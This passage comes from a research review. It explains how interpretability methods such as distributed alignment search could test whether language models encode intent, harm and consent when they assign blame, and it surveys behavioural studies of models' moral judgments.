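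In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues tried it on a small network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer was "true" if both pairs matched or if neither did. DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA for a causal model that uses the obvious method, checking each pair and then comparing the results. A search over groups of neurons, without any rotation, reached only 60%. A rival causal model that merely stores the identity of the first object also gives the right answers, but its IIA never rose above 55%, about what guessing would achieve. Researchers could compare theories of blame in the same way, by running DAS once for each theory.

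A further step is to search within the directions that DAS has found. In a language task, Geiger and colleagues found a part of the hidden state that aligned perfectly with whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They then learned a second rotation inside that part and could split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the network had stored the words rather than the relation between them. Similarly, a part that seems to carry Mara's intent might carry only the verb.

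### Learning how many dimensions to swap

If k, the number of dimensions swapped, is too small, the swap may transfer only some of the information about intent, and if it is too large, the swap may also transfer information about consent. With ordinary DAS, the researcher has to try different values of k, and trying every value for a hidden state of 1,024 numbers would take 1,024 runs.

Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns k together with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value comes from the source. The weights are close to 1 inside a boundary and close to 0 outside it, with a gradual slope between, so training can shift the boundary in small steps. The researchers lower a setting called the temperature during training, which steepens the slope until it is nearly vertical. For the final test, they round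 every weight to 0 or 1, so each coordinate comes entirely from the base or entirely from the source, as in an ordinary swap.

Their experiment is the closest in form to the blame rule, because both involve a conjunction. They told Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model, to say yes only if an item cost between, say, $1.30 and $8.55. One hypothesis was that Alpaca separately checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and says yes if both are true. Alpaca gave the right answer 85% of the time, and this hypothesis reached an IIA of 86% at the best location. Two other hypotheses, in which Alpaca computes the midpoint of the range or stores the range as a single unit, peaked at 70% and 72%, although they would solve the task equally well. Where the method found an alignment, each variable needed only 5–10% of the hidden state.

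The alignment also carried over to new conditions. When Wu and colleagues trained it on one price range and tested it on another, its IIA did not fall. IIA was almost as high when they put irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". The equivalent for blame would be to learn the intent directions on stories about knives and test them on stories about poison or gossip.

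### Swapping intent or copying the answer

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 86% is meaningful only in comparison with the score a useless swap would get, which can be higher than 86% for the blame rule.

Three yes-or-no factors make eight kinds of story, and so 8 × 8 = 64 kinds of base and source pair. Twenty stories of each kind would give 25,600 actual pairs in the same proportions. Suppose the researcher swaps intent in every pair. Under the rule, intent affects blame only if the base story contains harm without consent, which is true of two kinds of base, the accident and the stabbing. For each of these, four of the eight kinds of source have a different value of intent. The swap should therefore change the verdict in 2 × 4 = 8 of the 64 kinds of pair and leave it unchanged in the other 56. The 8 are the informative pairs, which Geiger and colleagues called "impactful" in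 2021.

A swap that does nothing is right in those 56 cases, so its IIA is 87.5%. A researcher could get this score by copying a part of the hidden state that the network never uses.

Another useless swap copies the source's verdict instead of its intent. This can easily happen late in the network, where the hidden state at the last token already contains the answer. For the six kinds of base in which intent makes no difference, the rule always gives "no". Seven of the eight kinds of source also have the verdict "no", so the copied verdict is right in 42 of these 48 pairs. For the accident and the stabbing, it is right with five of the eight sources, or 10 of 16 pairs. The swap therefore scores 52 out of 64, or 81.25%.

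The table gives the number of correct verdicts for these and some other swaps. The last column covers the 12 pairs in which the source's verdict differs from the one the rule gives after the swap.

| Effect of the swap | All 64 pairs | 8 informative pairs | 12 pairs where copying fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers intent alone | 64 | 8 | 12 |
| Changes nothing | 56 | 0 | 9 |
| Copies the source's verdict | 52 | 5 | 0 |
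| Makes every verdict "no" | 56 | 4 | 6 |
| Transfers intent and consent together | 56 | 6 | 6 |

The informative pairs detect a swap that does nothing, but copying the source's verdict still gets five of the eight right. In one of the five, the source is a deliberate stabbing and the base is the accident, and the source's verdict and the predicted verdict are both "yes". In the other four, the stabbing is the base and an unintended act is the source. Under the conjunction rule, nobody is to blame for an unintended act, so the source's verdict and the predicted verdict are both "no". Pairs that should change a "yes" to a "no" therefore can't show, under this rule, whether the swap transferred intent or only the verdict.

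The accident and the splinter story can separate them. Both stories have the verdict "no", but the rule predicts "yes" after the swap, so a "yes" can't have been copied from either prompt. Only three of the 64 kinds of pair have this property, and all three use the accident as the base. The source can be the splinter story, a deliberate attempt that fails, or a failed attempt that Tom had agreed to.

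A swap that pushed every verdict towards "yes" would pass all three kinds of pair, so the researcher also needs pairs in which the verdict should stay "no". If Mara's intent in the stabbing replaces her intent in the splinter story, she should remain blameless, since she meant to make the cut in both and Tom still asked for it. If the swap copied the answer instead of the intent, the verdict would change to "yes". Of the 12 pairs in the last column, six have a predicted verdict of "yes" and six of "no".

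Tasks with more possible answers make the distinction easier to see. In an example from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), the base question has options labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is right. The source question has options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is right. The model should answer A, the fourth option in the base, if the swap transfers the position of the right option, and D if the swap copies the answer. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) has an arithmetic version in which the base gives 14, the source gives 18 and the swap should give 19.

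Mueller and colleagues ran swaps of this multiple-choice kind on several models. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2, copying the entire hidden state transferred the answer letter with 100% accuracy at the best layer, but the position of the correct option with only 77%. DAS reached 97% for the letter and 93% for the position. Copying the entire hidden state therefore transfers an answer more reliably than the variable that leads to it, and it is a good baseline for experiments on blame.

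Mueller and colleagues warn that choosing pairs at random can leave out the most important cases or include too few of them. In one of their tasks, they choose swaps so that half should change the output and half should not. Training pairs need the same care. If DAS trains equally on all 64 kinds of pair, it learns to leave the verdict unchanged in 56 of them. A researcher could use the eight informative kinds more often, then report scores for informative and uninformative pairs separately, which would also show whether the swap disturbs verdicts that it should leave alone.

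Randomly chosen directions give another baseline. When Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with a random one, IIA for the two-limit hypothesis fell from 83% to 53% at one of the best locations. For the two rival hypotheses, a random rotation scored about 60%, because of how often their swaps should change the answer. On the 64 blame pairs, swapping a few random directions would probably have little effect on the verdict and so score close to 87.5%.

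All these figures assume that the network follows the rule before any swap, so the researcher has to check this first on the eight kinds of story. If the network already blames Mara for the accident, the rule is wrong about its verdicts, and a swap can't repair that. Mueller and colleagues discard examples that the model gets wrong, but a moral vignette may have no agreed right answer. Muratore and Mathis instead train the swap on the model's own answers, whether right or wrong. In their test on science questions, when the model was wrong about the source question, a swap trained on its own answer probabilities transferred its answer 86% of the time, compared with 72% for a swap trained on the correct answers. For blame, this suggests fitting the rule to the network's own verdicts on ordinary vignettes and using the fitted rule to predict the results of swaps.

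### Degrees of blame

A yes-or-no score misses most of a swap's effect. If a swap raises the probability of "yes" from 2% to 45%, the verdict is still "no", and IIA counts the swap as a complete failure.

Such changes show up in the log-odds of blame, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The log-odds are 0 when the two answers are equally likely, positive when "yes" is more likely and negative when "no" is. They also equal the difference between the network's raw scores for the two words. Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction allows for measures like this, because it lets the researcher choose how to compare the two models' outputs, which swaps to include and how to summarise the results. IIA is the special case that counts exact matches and takes the average.

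A simple graded score is the share of the expected change that the swap produces. Suppose the log-odds are −2 for the accident, 3 for a matching story in which Mara cuts Tom on purpose, and 1 for the accident after the swap. The swap produced 3 of the 5 units of difference between the stories, or 60%. The other 40% may be missing because the researcher found only part of the representation of intent, or because the deliberate version contains words such as "stabs" that could affect the verdict directly.

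A causal model can also predict the log-odds themselves. Mueller and colleagues do this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". Their causal model predicts how strongly the network prefers "Mary" to "John", as a weighted sum of two yes-or-no variables that concern the identity and the position of the repeated name. They score each swap by the squared difference between the predicted and actual preference. DAS had an average error of 2.2 for position and 2.1 for identity, compared with 2.5 and 2.8 for copying whole components. The sum model of blame has the same form:

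log-odds of blame = w + aI + bH − cC.

The researcher can estimate the four numbers from ordinary prompts and then test whether they predict the log-odds after a swap. A useful baseline is the error from assuming the swap changes nothing.

Log-odds don't show whether the model is still likely to give either answer. If a swap reduces the probability of "yes" from 30% to 0.3% and that of "no" from 60% to 0.6%, the log-odds stay the same, although the model will now almost certainly produce some other word. Muratore and Mathis therefore measure the total probability of the listed answers separately from how it divides between them. They also extend the log-odds to longer lists by comparing each of the other answers with the last one on the list. A four-grade scale of blame like Yu and colleagues' would give three log-odds.

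### Testing how the factors combine

Yes-or-no verdicts don't distinguish the conjunction model from a sum model with a threshold. Suppose the network computes I + H − C and answers "yes" if the total is above 1.5. The total exceeds 1.5 only with intent and harm but no consent, so this rule gives the same verdict as the conjunction for all eight kinds of story and after every possible swap of the three factors. The two models therefore always have the same IIA. The general reason, as Muratore and Mathis point out, is that IIA depends only on the high-level model's output and not on how the model computes it.

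Graded scores can distinguish the two models. In the base story, Mara carries the knife past Tom without touching him or meaning him any harm, and he has not agreed to anything. The researcher transfers intent alone, harm alone, and then both at once. An interchange intervention can use several sources, so intent could come from the splinter story and harm from another accident. The table shows what the log-odds of blame might be under each model.

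| Transferred into the base story | Conjunction | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | −3 |
| Intent | −3 | −1 |
| Harm | −3 | −1 |
| Intent and harm | 1 | 1 |

Both columns have the same verdicts, "no" three times and then "yes". But in the sum column, intent adds 2 with or without harm, which is a main effect without an interaction. In the conjunction column, intent adds nothing without harm and 4 with it. The size of the interaction is the effect of intent with harm minus its effect without harm, which is 0 for the sum and 4 for the conjunction.

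Researchers need to choose the scale before the experiment, because effects that a network simply adds in log-odds can look like an interaction in probabilities. The log-odds in the sum column convert to probabilities of about 5%, 27%, 27% and 73%, so intent adds 22 percentage points without harm and 46 with it. Cushman's additive pattern raises the same problem, since it comes from a seven-point scale of blame and no one knows which scale for a network corresponds to it.

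Swapping intent and harm at once requires directions that don't overlap, or one swap would partly overwrite the other. Geiger and colleagues train DAS to find such directions by mixing swaps of one variable with swaps of two. Finding two variables together seems to be slightly harder than finding one at a time. In the price experiment by Wu and colleagues, the best IIA was 90% for the lower limit alone and 86% for both limits together.

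To test consent, the researcher can repeat the four measurements with a base story in which Tom has agreed to be cut. The conjunction model predicts that the interaction between intent and harm will vanish, because Mara can't be blameworthy once Tom has consented. The sum model predicts that intent and harm will each add as much blame as before, starting from a lower level.

The fork model predicts an interaction of another kind, because preventability matters in it only when intent is absent. Muratore and Mathis write such conditions as a gate, g, which is 1 if the swapped variable matters for the base prompt and 0 if it doesn't:

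expected answer = g × source's value + (1 − g) × base's own answer.

The source's value here can come from a separate question about the source story, such as "Could Mara have prevented this?" It must not be the model's verdict on blame, because the researcher would then be training the swap to copy the answer. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, the expected probability of blame for an accident after the swap is also 80%. For a deliberate act, the swap is expected to leave the probability of blame unchanged.

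## Which scenarios and controls separate a moral factor from the cues that accompany it?

If researchers train distributed alignment search (DAS) only on stories in which violent verbs and intent occur together, it may find directions that encode the verb but score as well as directions that encode intent. To tell the two apart, researchers need stories that contain violent verbs without intent, or intent without violent verbs. They also need comparison swaps to show how high the score can get when the result is meaningless.

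### Crossing the facts

A crossed design includes every combination of the facts under study. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) builds one from a causal graph with three facts: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acts or fails to prevent it. GPT-4 wrote the parts of each story, and the researchers joined them into eight versions of each of 50 scenarios. In one scenario, Noor, an architect, can renovate a park, but residents will be unable to use it for a while. In some versions they lose the use of it only if she goes ahead, and in others the city will start construction there anyway.

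This set tests only how verdicts respond to the text, and it doesn't vary consent, but some of its precautions are still useful. The researchers had 80 people rate how bad the harms and how good the benefits seemed in ten of the scenarios, to check that the two were matched. The main experiment used only mild harms, because earlier work found that severe harm can overshadow other factors. A model may blame Mara for Tom's death whatever else the story contains, but intent and consent can still affect its verdict if he is only bruised.

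Crossing the facts leaves the cues in place. When the harm to the park is inevitable, the story includes the phrase "would still happen because of" and names another cause. A model could learn which verdict usually goes with that phrase without working out what depends on Noor.

Blame for an accident depends on how preventable it was, so Mara should take the same amount of care in every accident scenario. Otherwise, a swap between two accidents could change the verdict for a good reason unrelated to intent.

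The writer of a vignette can also be wrong about what it conveys. Liga and colleagues had five annotators rate 242 pairs of moral and non-moral phrases without telling them which category each pair belonged to. Before collecting any ratings, they decided to keep a pair only if at least four annotators agreed with its intended reading, and they kept 227. Annotators could check the blame vignettes in the same way, by saying whether Mara meant to hurt Tom, whether he was hurt and whether he validly consented.

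### Crossing the words with the facts

The next step is to vary the usual cue for each factor separately from the factor itself.

| Factor | Cue without the factor | Factor without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Mara slips on a wet floor, and her knife stabs Tom's arm | Mara waits until Tom leans on the door, then opens it |
| Harm | Tom screams, but the blade has only torn his sleeve | Tom laughs it off, and later loses the feeling in two fingers |
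| Consent | Tom agrees after Mara threatens to tell his boss a secret | Tom nods and holds still |

Three factors and three cues, each present or absent, give 2⁶ = 64 kinds of vignette. Ordinary stories cover only the eight in which every cue matches its factor. Each factor value also needs several wordings, because if every deliberate act were described as done "on purpose", that phrase would become a new cue.

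A scenario can separate consent from the word "agreed" by having Tom agree under threat or after a lie about what he is agreeing to. Other lies work less well because, as Sommers found, people often think that someone who was deceived into agreeing still consented. A model that treats such agreement as consent may therefore be judging as people do.

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of design to code. The researchers wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs. In the first program of each set, the comments and names match what the code does. In the second, the researchers changed a cue, such as "even" to "odd", so that it no longer fits the code. In the third, they changed the code instead. These conflicts reduced four language models' accuracy at predicting a program's output by about 40 percentage points on average.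 For some models, almost half of the answers on conflicting programs followed the misleading cue. The researchers kept only pairs that produced a conflict in at least one of the four models, so cues probably mislead models less often in code generally.

They also counted answers that matched neither the cue nor the code, which separates reliance on cues from confusion. A yes-or-no verdict on blame has no third answer, so researchers would instead have to compare a model's errors on stories where the cue contradicts the fact with its errors on stories where the two agree.

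The two versions of a story should also have the same number of tokens, because a swap copies the hidden state from one position to the same position in another prompt, and an extra token shifts everything after it. A pair such as "bumps" and "slams" may have the same token count in one model but not in another. Abdelsalam and colleagues matched token counts across their four models, and Liga and colleagues matched them across 14.

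### A shortcut as a rival causal model

A suspicion that the model "just reacts to violent words" becomes testable once it has its own rule. The intent model is the conjunction rule, with I for intent, H for harm and C for consent. The hostile-word model replaces I with V, which is 1 if the story describes the contact with a violent verb:

blame = V × H × (1 − C).

If every deliberate act in the stories has a violent verb and no accident does, the variables for intent (I) and violent verb (V) are always equal. The two models then give DAS identical training targets, so training on those stories cannot distinguish between them.

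The following set of stories can separate a moral factor from the cues that accompany it. In the base story, Mara loses her balance in a crowded corridor and her shoulder bumps into Tom, who gets a small bruise. The four source stories take place at rugby practice, where Tom has agreed to full contact, including accidents. Mara either loses her balance or takes aim, and her shoulder either bumps or slams into him. He gets the same small bruise each time.

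Both models give the verdict "no" for all five stories, because the base has neither intent nor a violent verb and the sources all have consent. The researcher now copies the part of the hidden state that supposedly carries intent from each source into the corridor story. The verdict should depend on what that part really carries:

| Source story | Intent | Violent verb | The source's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
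| Loses her balance, bumps | no | no | no |
| Loses her balance, slams | no | yes | no |
| Takes aim, bumps | yes | no | no |
| Takes aim, slams | yes | yes | no |

The two middle rows separate intent from the verb. The average score across all four rows is less useful here, because a part that encodes the verb would match the intent model in two of them, and so would a part that has no effect.

A network may well use both intent and the violent verb. Suppose the log-odds of blame after the four swaps are −2 with neither, −1 with only the violent verb, 1 with only intent, and 2 with both. Intent then adds 3 with either verb, and the violent verb adds 1 with or without intent, so the copied part carries mostly intent, along with some of the verb's effect.

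The researcher should first get the network's verdict on a corridor story in which Mara loses her balance and slams into Tom. If the network assigns her more blame than it does when "bumps" replaces "slams", the verb affects its verdicts, and the intent model is at best incomplete.

Other shortcuts can become rival models in the same way. For consent, the rival variable could be whether the story contains a word of agreement, and for harm, whether anyone screams. Mistaking a cue for a moral factor is a real risk, since the features that Liga and colleagues located in moral prompts turned out to respond mostly to the word "morally".

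### Changing intent without changing harm

Swapping intent should leave the rest of the story unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built partly on facts about cities, tests this kind of requirement with two scores. Suppose a researcher has found directions that seem to encode a city's continent. Copying them from "Tokyo is a large city" into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia", but copying them into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

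- Cause is the share of swaps after which a question about the target attribute gets the source's value.
- Iso, for isolation, is the share of swaps after which a question about another attribute keeps the base's value.
- The overall score, Disentangle, is the average of the two.

In Mara's case, the base is the corridor accident and the source is a story in which she aims at Tom and misses. Swapping intent should change the answer to "Did Mara mean to hit Tom?" from "no" to "yes" and leave the answer to "Was Tom hurt?" as "yes". Swapping harm should change the answer about Tom to "no" and leave the answer about Mara's intent as "no". The source has to differ from the base in both factors, because if Tom were hurt in both stories, the answer about harm would stay the same even if the intent swap copied everything.

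In Huang and colleagues' tests on Llama2-7B, copying the whole hidden state scored about 40%. DAS scored 57% both on new entities, such as cities, and on new prompts. Multi-task DAS, whose training penalizes swaps that change the other attributes, scored 60% on new entities and 66% on new prompts. Copying more directions generally raised Cause but lowered Iso.

No method could change a city's country without also affecting its language, although language and continent could be separated. All five methods trained with labels had trouble separating the same pairs of attributes, which suggests that these attributes are linked in the model itself.

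Intent and harm might be linked in one direction only. If a model infers intent from harm, as people do in Knobe's studies, then copying harm into a story could change its answer about Mara's intent. A low Iso score for harm would then reflect how the model judges. This would not explain why swapping intent changed the model's answer about a bruise that the story plainly describes.

The experiment needs to ask the model about both intent and blame, because a swap could change its answer to "Did Mara mean to?" without changing its verdict on blame. This concern is drawn by analogy from a different task. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used DAS on a task where an object's colour determines who receives it. In one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on one set of directions always changed the colour the model reported but never changed the recipient, which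 other directions controlled. In a second model, Falcon3-3B, the colour directions also changed the recipient about half the time.

### Learning on some stories and testing on others

The directions that DAS finds form a subspace of the hidden state. If that subspace encodes intent, it should do so in stories that DAS never saw during training. Splitting the vignettes at random is a weak test because the same phrases appear in both the training and test sets. Huang and colleagues hold out either entities, such as cities, or whole prompt templates. For blame, researchers could hold out some wordings of intent, some types of scenario and all the cue-reversed stories.

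Steele and colleagues ran a transfer test on prompts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They trained a subspace to control which colour the model gives in one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied it unchanged to others, such as beliefs and memories. They scored the result with a transfer index:

index = (success in new contexts − success of a random subspace) / (success in the original context − success of a random subspace).

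If an intent subspace worked on 90% of knife stories and 75% of gossip stories, and a random subspace worked on 40% of both, the index would be (75 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.7. Steele and colleagues chose 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism. Their three models averaged 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89, although individual training runs for two of the models fell below the threshold. Their prompts share short templates and a list of four colours, so transfer between them is an easier test than transfer from knife stories to gossip stories.

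Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied a harder case in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They asked Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct whether a university should admit an applicant or a company should hire one. The prompts listed qualifications and gave a name that suggested the applicant's race. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names.

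Nguyen and Tan used DAS to look for a race subspace. They had no causal model of admissions, so the target for each swap was the language model's own answer to the base profile with the source's name on it. A study of blame could also use the model's verdict on a rewritten base story as the target, but the rewriting would bring back the cue words. Using 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, Nguyen and Tan reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 85% for admissions and 84% for hiring. The best IIA for LLaMA was 72%.

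They then applied Gemma's subspaces to new settings in two ways. One was an ordinary swap, and the other replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races, to see whether this made decisions fairer. Their bias score runs from 0, when race makes no difference, to 50.

| Learned on → tested on | Swaps | Bias score after averaging | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
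| Admissions → hiring | worse than a subspace learned on hiring | 7.3 → 2.7 | +4 points |
| Hiring → admissions | near random | 11.9 → 8.3 | +0.4 points |
| Sentences → bulleted list | no better than a random subspace | 9.5 → 3.1 | −37 points |
| Bulleted list → sentences | better than baselines | 10.9 → 6.4 | +2 points |
| Name → stated race | no better than a random subspace | 22.3 → 4.8 | +21 points |
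| Stated race → name | better than baselines | 12.0 → 4.4 | +12 points |

The fifth row is the most relevant to separating a factor from its cues. A name is a cue to race, and the subspace learned from names did not transfer to prompts that stated the applicant's race outright. Averaging the subspace reduced bias there, but averaging the entire hidden state worked about as well. The subspace may therefore have carried something about names. Transfer from stated race to names partly worked, so the two representations probably overlap.

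The failure with bulleted lists is harder to interpret because the prompts differed in more than format. Gemma's sentence prompt included an instruction to be very selective and a university acceptance rate of 1%, while its list prompt included an instruction to consider carefully and a rate of 20%. In LLaMA, averaging did not meaningfully reduce bias in any new setting.

Averaging generalized from admissions to hiring much better than swapping did. Nguyen and Tan point out that reducing bias only requires disturbing part of the race representation, while a swap has to insert the right value. For the same reason, erasing some directions and finding that Mara's intent matters less is weaker evidence than copying her intent into a new story and getting the predicted verdict.

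### Comparison swaps

Copying a random subspace of the same size shows how much effect comes from copying that many directions alone. This effect can be large. In one test by Steele and colleagues, copying a single random direction produced the target answer 58% of the time, compared with 88% for one learned direction and 100% for four. In another test, the researchers added each of three random directions to the hidden state under identical conditions, and the share of changed answers ranged from 2% to 57%. They therefore used 20 random directions as the baseline for tests that add a direction.

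Nguyen and Tan found that random swaps sometimes beat the learned subspace for jobs such as HR specialist, where Gemma showed little bias and few swaps should have changed the decision. Researchers can avoid this problem by separately scoring the pairs in which a swap should change the decision.

A morally irrelevant variable, such as the colour of Tom's shirt, allows two further checks. The researcher can learn a subspace for shirt colour from questions about the shirt and confirm that swapping it doesn't affect blame. They can also run DAS on an absurd rule under which Mara is to blame whenever the shirt is red. If swaps change blame according to that rule on new stories, DAS can impose a pattern that the network doesn't normally follow, and a high score for intent is weaker evidence that the network uses intent.

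As a related check, Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to a network with random weights, which could not do their price task. IIA reached up to 69%, about the score from always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0% in every new setting. Transfer tests can therefore reveal an alignment that exists only by chance.

Swaps between stories with the same factor value measure how much the subspace encodes besides that factor. If Mara loses her balance in both the corridor story and the rugby story, copying the intent subspace from one to the other should barely change the log-odds of blame. Suppose it raises them by 2, and copying the subspace from a story where she takes aim raises them by 3. Most of the apparent effect of intent would then come from the change of scenario or wording.

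All of these comparisons need to be repeated at several tokens and layers, because information moves as the network processes a prompt. In the Python experiments, the effect of copying the hidden state peaked around layer 2 at the changed words, around layers 10 and 11 at a few words in between, and around layers 23 to 26 at the final token. In Gemma, race swaps reached 66% at the end of the applicant's name and 85% at the end of the prompt. Nguyen and Tan suspect that the earlier positions were misaligned because the names had different token counts. Layers also differ in how well they separate attributes. In Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues could change a city's country fairly reliably from layer 8, but Iso was 0.5 there and rose to 0.8 by layer 16.

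The more locations researchers test, the more likely one is to score well by luck. Seven layers at 20 tokens already give 140 locations. Liga and colleagues found that model components look more specific than they are when tested on the same pairs used to select them. Researchers should therefore use one set of stories to choose the location for intent and another to report its score.

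## Do models' verdicts respond to intent, harm and consent in the prompt?

Copying intent from one prompt into another can change a model's verdict only if the verdict depends on intent. Rewriting the story and asking the model again is the easiest way to check this, but it covers only the first part of the full test. Researchers have run many such experiments on intent and harm, and far fewer on consent.

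### Intent and harm

A model can agree with people about who behaved well but disagree about that person's motives. Wu and Dreher showed this in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), using a story about a physician who either stays silent about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people (125 and 742 participants) rated the physician's moral character and four possible motives on a six-point scale. The table shows each rating when the physician reported the fraud minus the rating when the physician stayed silent. The human figures come from the smaller group.

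| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanted personal advantage | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both rated the physician's character more highly after a report. But people also rated the physician as more hostile and saw no greater wish to help, while every model rated the wish to help higher and hostility ratings did not change consistently across models. People who saw the physician as hostile gave lower ratings for character, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. A causal model with weights fitted to the human ratings would overstate how much hostile motives affect these language models' judgments.

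Wu and Dreher point out that the models' ratings bunched near the top of the scale, which can distort such comparisons. The story also varies what the physician does but doesn't state the physician's motive. The results therefore show which motives the models attribute, but provide little evidence of how a verdict changes when a story states the motive.

One of the five models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave almost the same character rating for silence (4.09) as for going to a newspaper (4.08). Its average ratings still had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ones, but a correlation across only four conditions can be high even when one important contrast is missing. Dasdan and colleagues study this model, and its size makes it convenient for experiments on hidden states. But there is almost no difference in the verdict to explain when the physician's choice is swapped between these two stories.

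Other recent results concern facts related to intent and harm. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), both people and models judged patients less responsible if they had given up a harmful behaviour after diagnosis. But the models did not act on such judgments when making healthcare decisions, so a swap that changes a judgment of responsibility might not change a decision. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Qwen3 condemned an act more strongly when it rated the act as more harmful. Both ratings come from the model, so this is weaker evidence than a change in verdict after a researcher changes the harm.

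*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) used seven language models to repeat a human experiment on preventability, which determines blame for accidents in the fork model. Each story describes an accident that followed when someone failed to take a precaution, and states how common the precaution is (90% or 10% of people take it) and whether it is cheap or expensive. When the precaution was common, negligence ratings on a 21-point scale were 5.0 points higher for people and 9.7 points higher for the models. When it was cheap, ratings were 1.1 points higher for people, which was not statistically significant, and 4.4 points higher for the models. The language models therefore respond to the kind of fact the fork model relies on, and more strongly than people do.

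Few recent studies that examine only models' verdicts vary an agent's intent while holding the harm fixed. Yu and colleagues build vignettes around intention and other factors in blame, but mainly to study models' hidden states. Most of the other direct tests date from 2023 and 2024.

### Earlier tests on GPT-4 and its contemporaries

In 2024, Fränken and colleagues asked 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 about ten of their scenarios, including the park renovation. Both people and models judged the agent's conduct less permissible, and the harm more intended, when the harm was a means to the good outcome or when it was avoidable. Whether the agent acted or failed to act made no clear difference. The two models' ratings correlated at 0.63 for permissibility but only 0.30 for intention, so here too the models gave similar verdicts but differed more on what the agent intended.

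A year earlier, *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had found that no model clearly judged harm as a side effect more permissible than harm as a means. The study used 62 stories from four published papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers from people for each. It measured a factor's effect as the difference in the average probability of "yes, it was permissible" between stories with one value of the factor and stories with the other. The stories differed in many other ways, which could easily have hidden a small effect. Fränken and colleagues compared versions of the same scenario, so their result is better evidence. The two studies agree about avoidability. In *MoCa*, GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude-v1 judged harm much more permissible if it would have happened anyway.

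GPT-4's verdicts matched people's on only 42% of the 62 stories, counting "ambiguous" as a third possible verdict. To check whether it had misunderstood the stories, Nie and colleagues asked it to explain ten of the verdicts on which it disagreed with people. It got the facts right in all ten. This suggests that GPT-4 took in the relevant facts but weighed them differently from people, although a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

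*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on Joshua Knobe's original story, among other tests. In the story, a company chairman approves a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also harm the environment in one version or help it in the other. In Knobe's experiment, 82% of people said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 23% said that he helped it intentionally. For GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1, the figures were 100% and 0%. Llama 2 Chat showed a weaker effect in the same direction.

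Almeida and colleagues also tested how the outcome affects judgments of the same conduct. When each model saw only one outcome, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat rated negligence, blame and punishment higher if the outcome was bad. The effects ranged from 1.4 to 6.0 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.8 for people. Part of that gap arises because repeated answers from a model vary less than answers from different people, so the same difference in points amounts to more standard deviations.

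When the researchers showed GPT-4 both outcomes together, its negligence ratings no longer differed significantly, but it still assigned more blame and punishment for the bad outcome. People showed a similar pattern. This conflicts with the inference model, in which harm raises blame only by making the agent seem more negligent or the act more deliberate. GPT-4's answers fit the sum model better because it has a direct arrow from harm to blame. Showing both outcomes affected the other language models differently. For Llama 2 Chat, most of the effects grew, including the one on negligence. A causal model that fits one network may therefore not fit another.

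### Consent

Withdrawn consent is a useful test because the story contains the usual cue for consent even though consent is absent. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) used it to look for a human bias in language models. People tend to rate victims as more moral than people who have not been wronged, but less so if the victim had agreed to some intimacy beforehand.

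In Liu's vignettes, Alicia meets Michael at a party. In one version he assaults her. In another she first agrees to sexual intimacy and then wants to stop, but he forces her to continue. Models rated Alicia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales. In the human study that Liu uses as a benchmark, earlier consent lowered her rating by 0.9 points, but no model showed such a drop.

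However, only two of the five models, ChatGPT 5 Instant and ChatGPT 5 Thinking, gave usable answers to both versions. Both gave Alicia the highest possible score, 9.0, each time, so the scale may have been too short to show a difference. The experiment also measures opinions of Alicia, so it might not detect a model that treated her first "yes" as consent to everything that followed and blamed Michael less, but still rated her character at 9.0.

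Arbel tested how models judge consent obtained by lies, using a story from Sommers's research. In the story, a customer wants reward points for a trip and hardly cares what he buys to get them. A sales clerk either lies about what the product is, passing off a camera as a bicycle, or falsely promises that the purchase will earn points. Eight models judged the story while playing 202 invented people, each with a described background and personality.

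| Average rating (1 to 7) | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, after a lie about the product | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent, after a lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| How much the lie about the product mattered | 5.46 | 5.00 |
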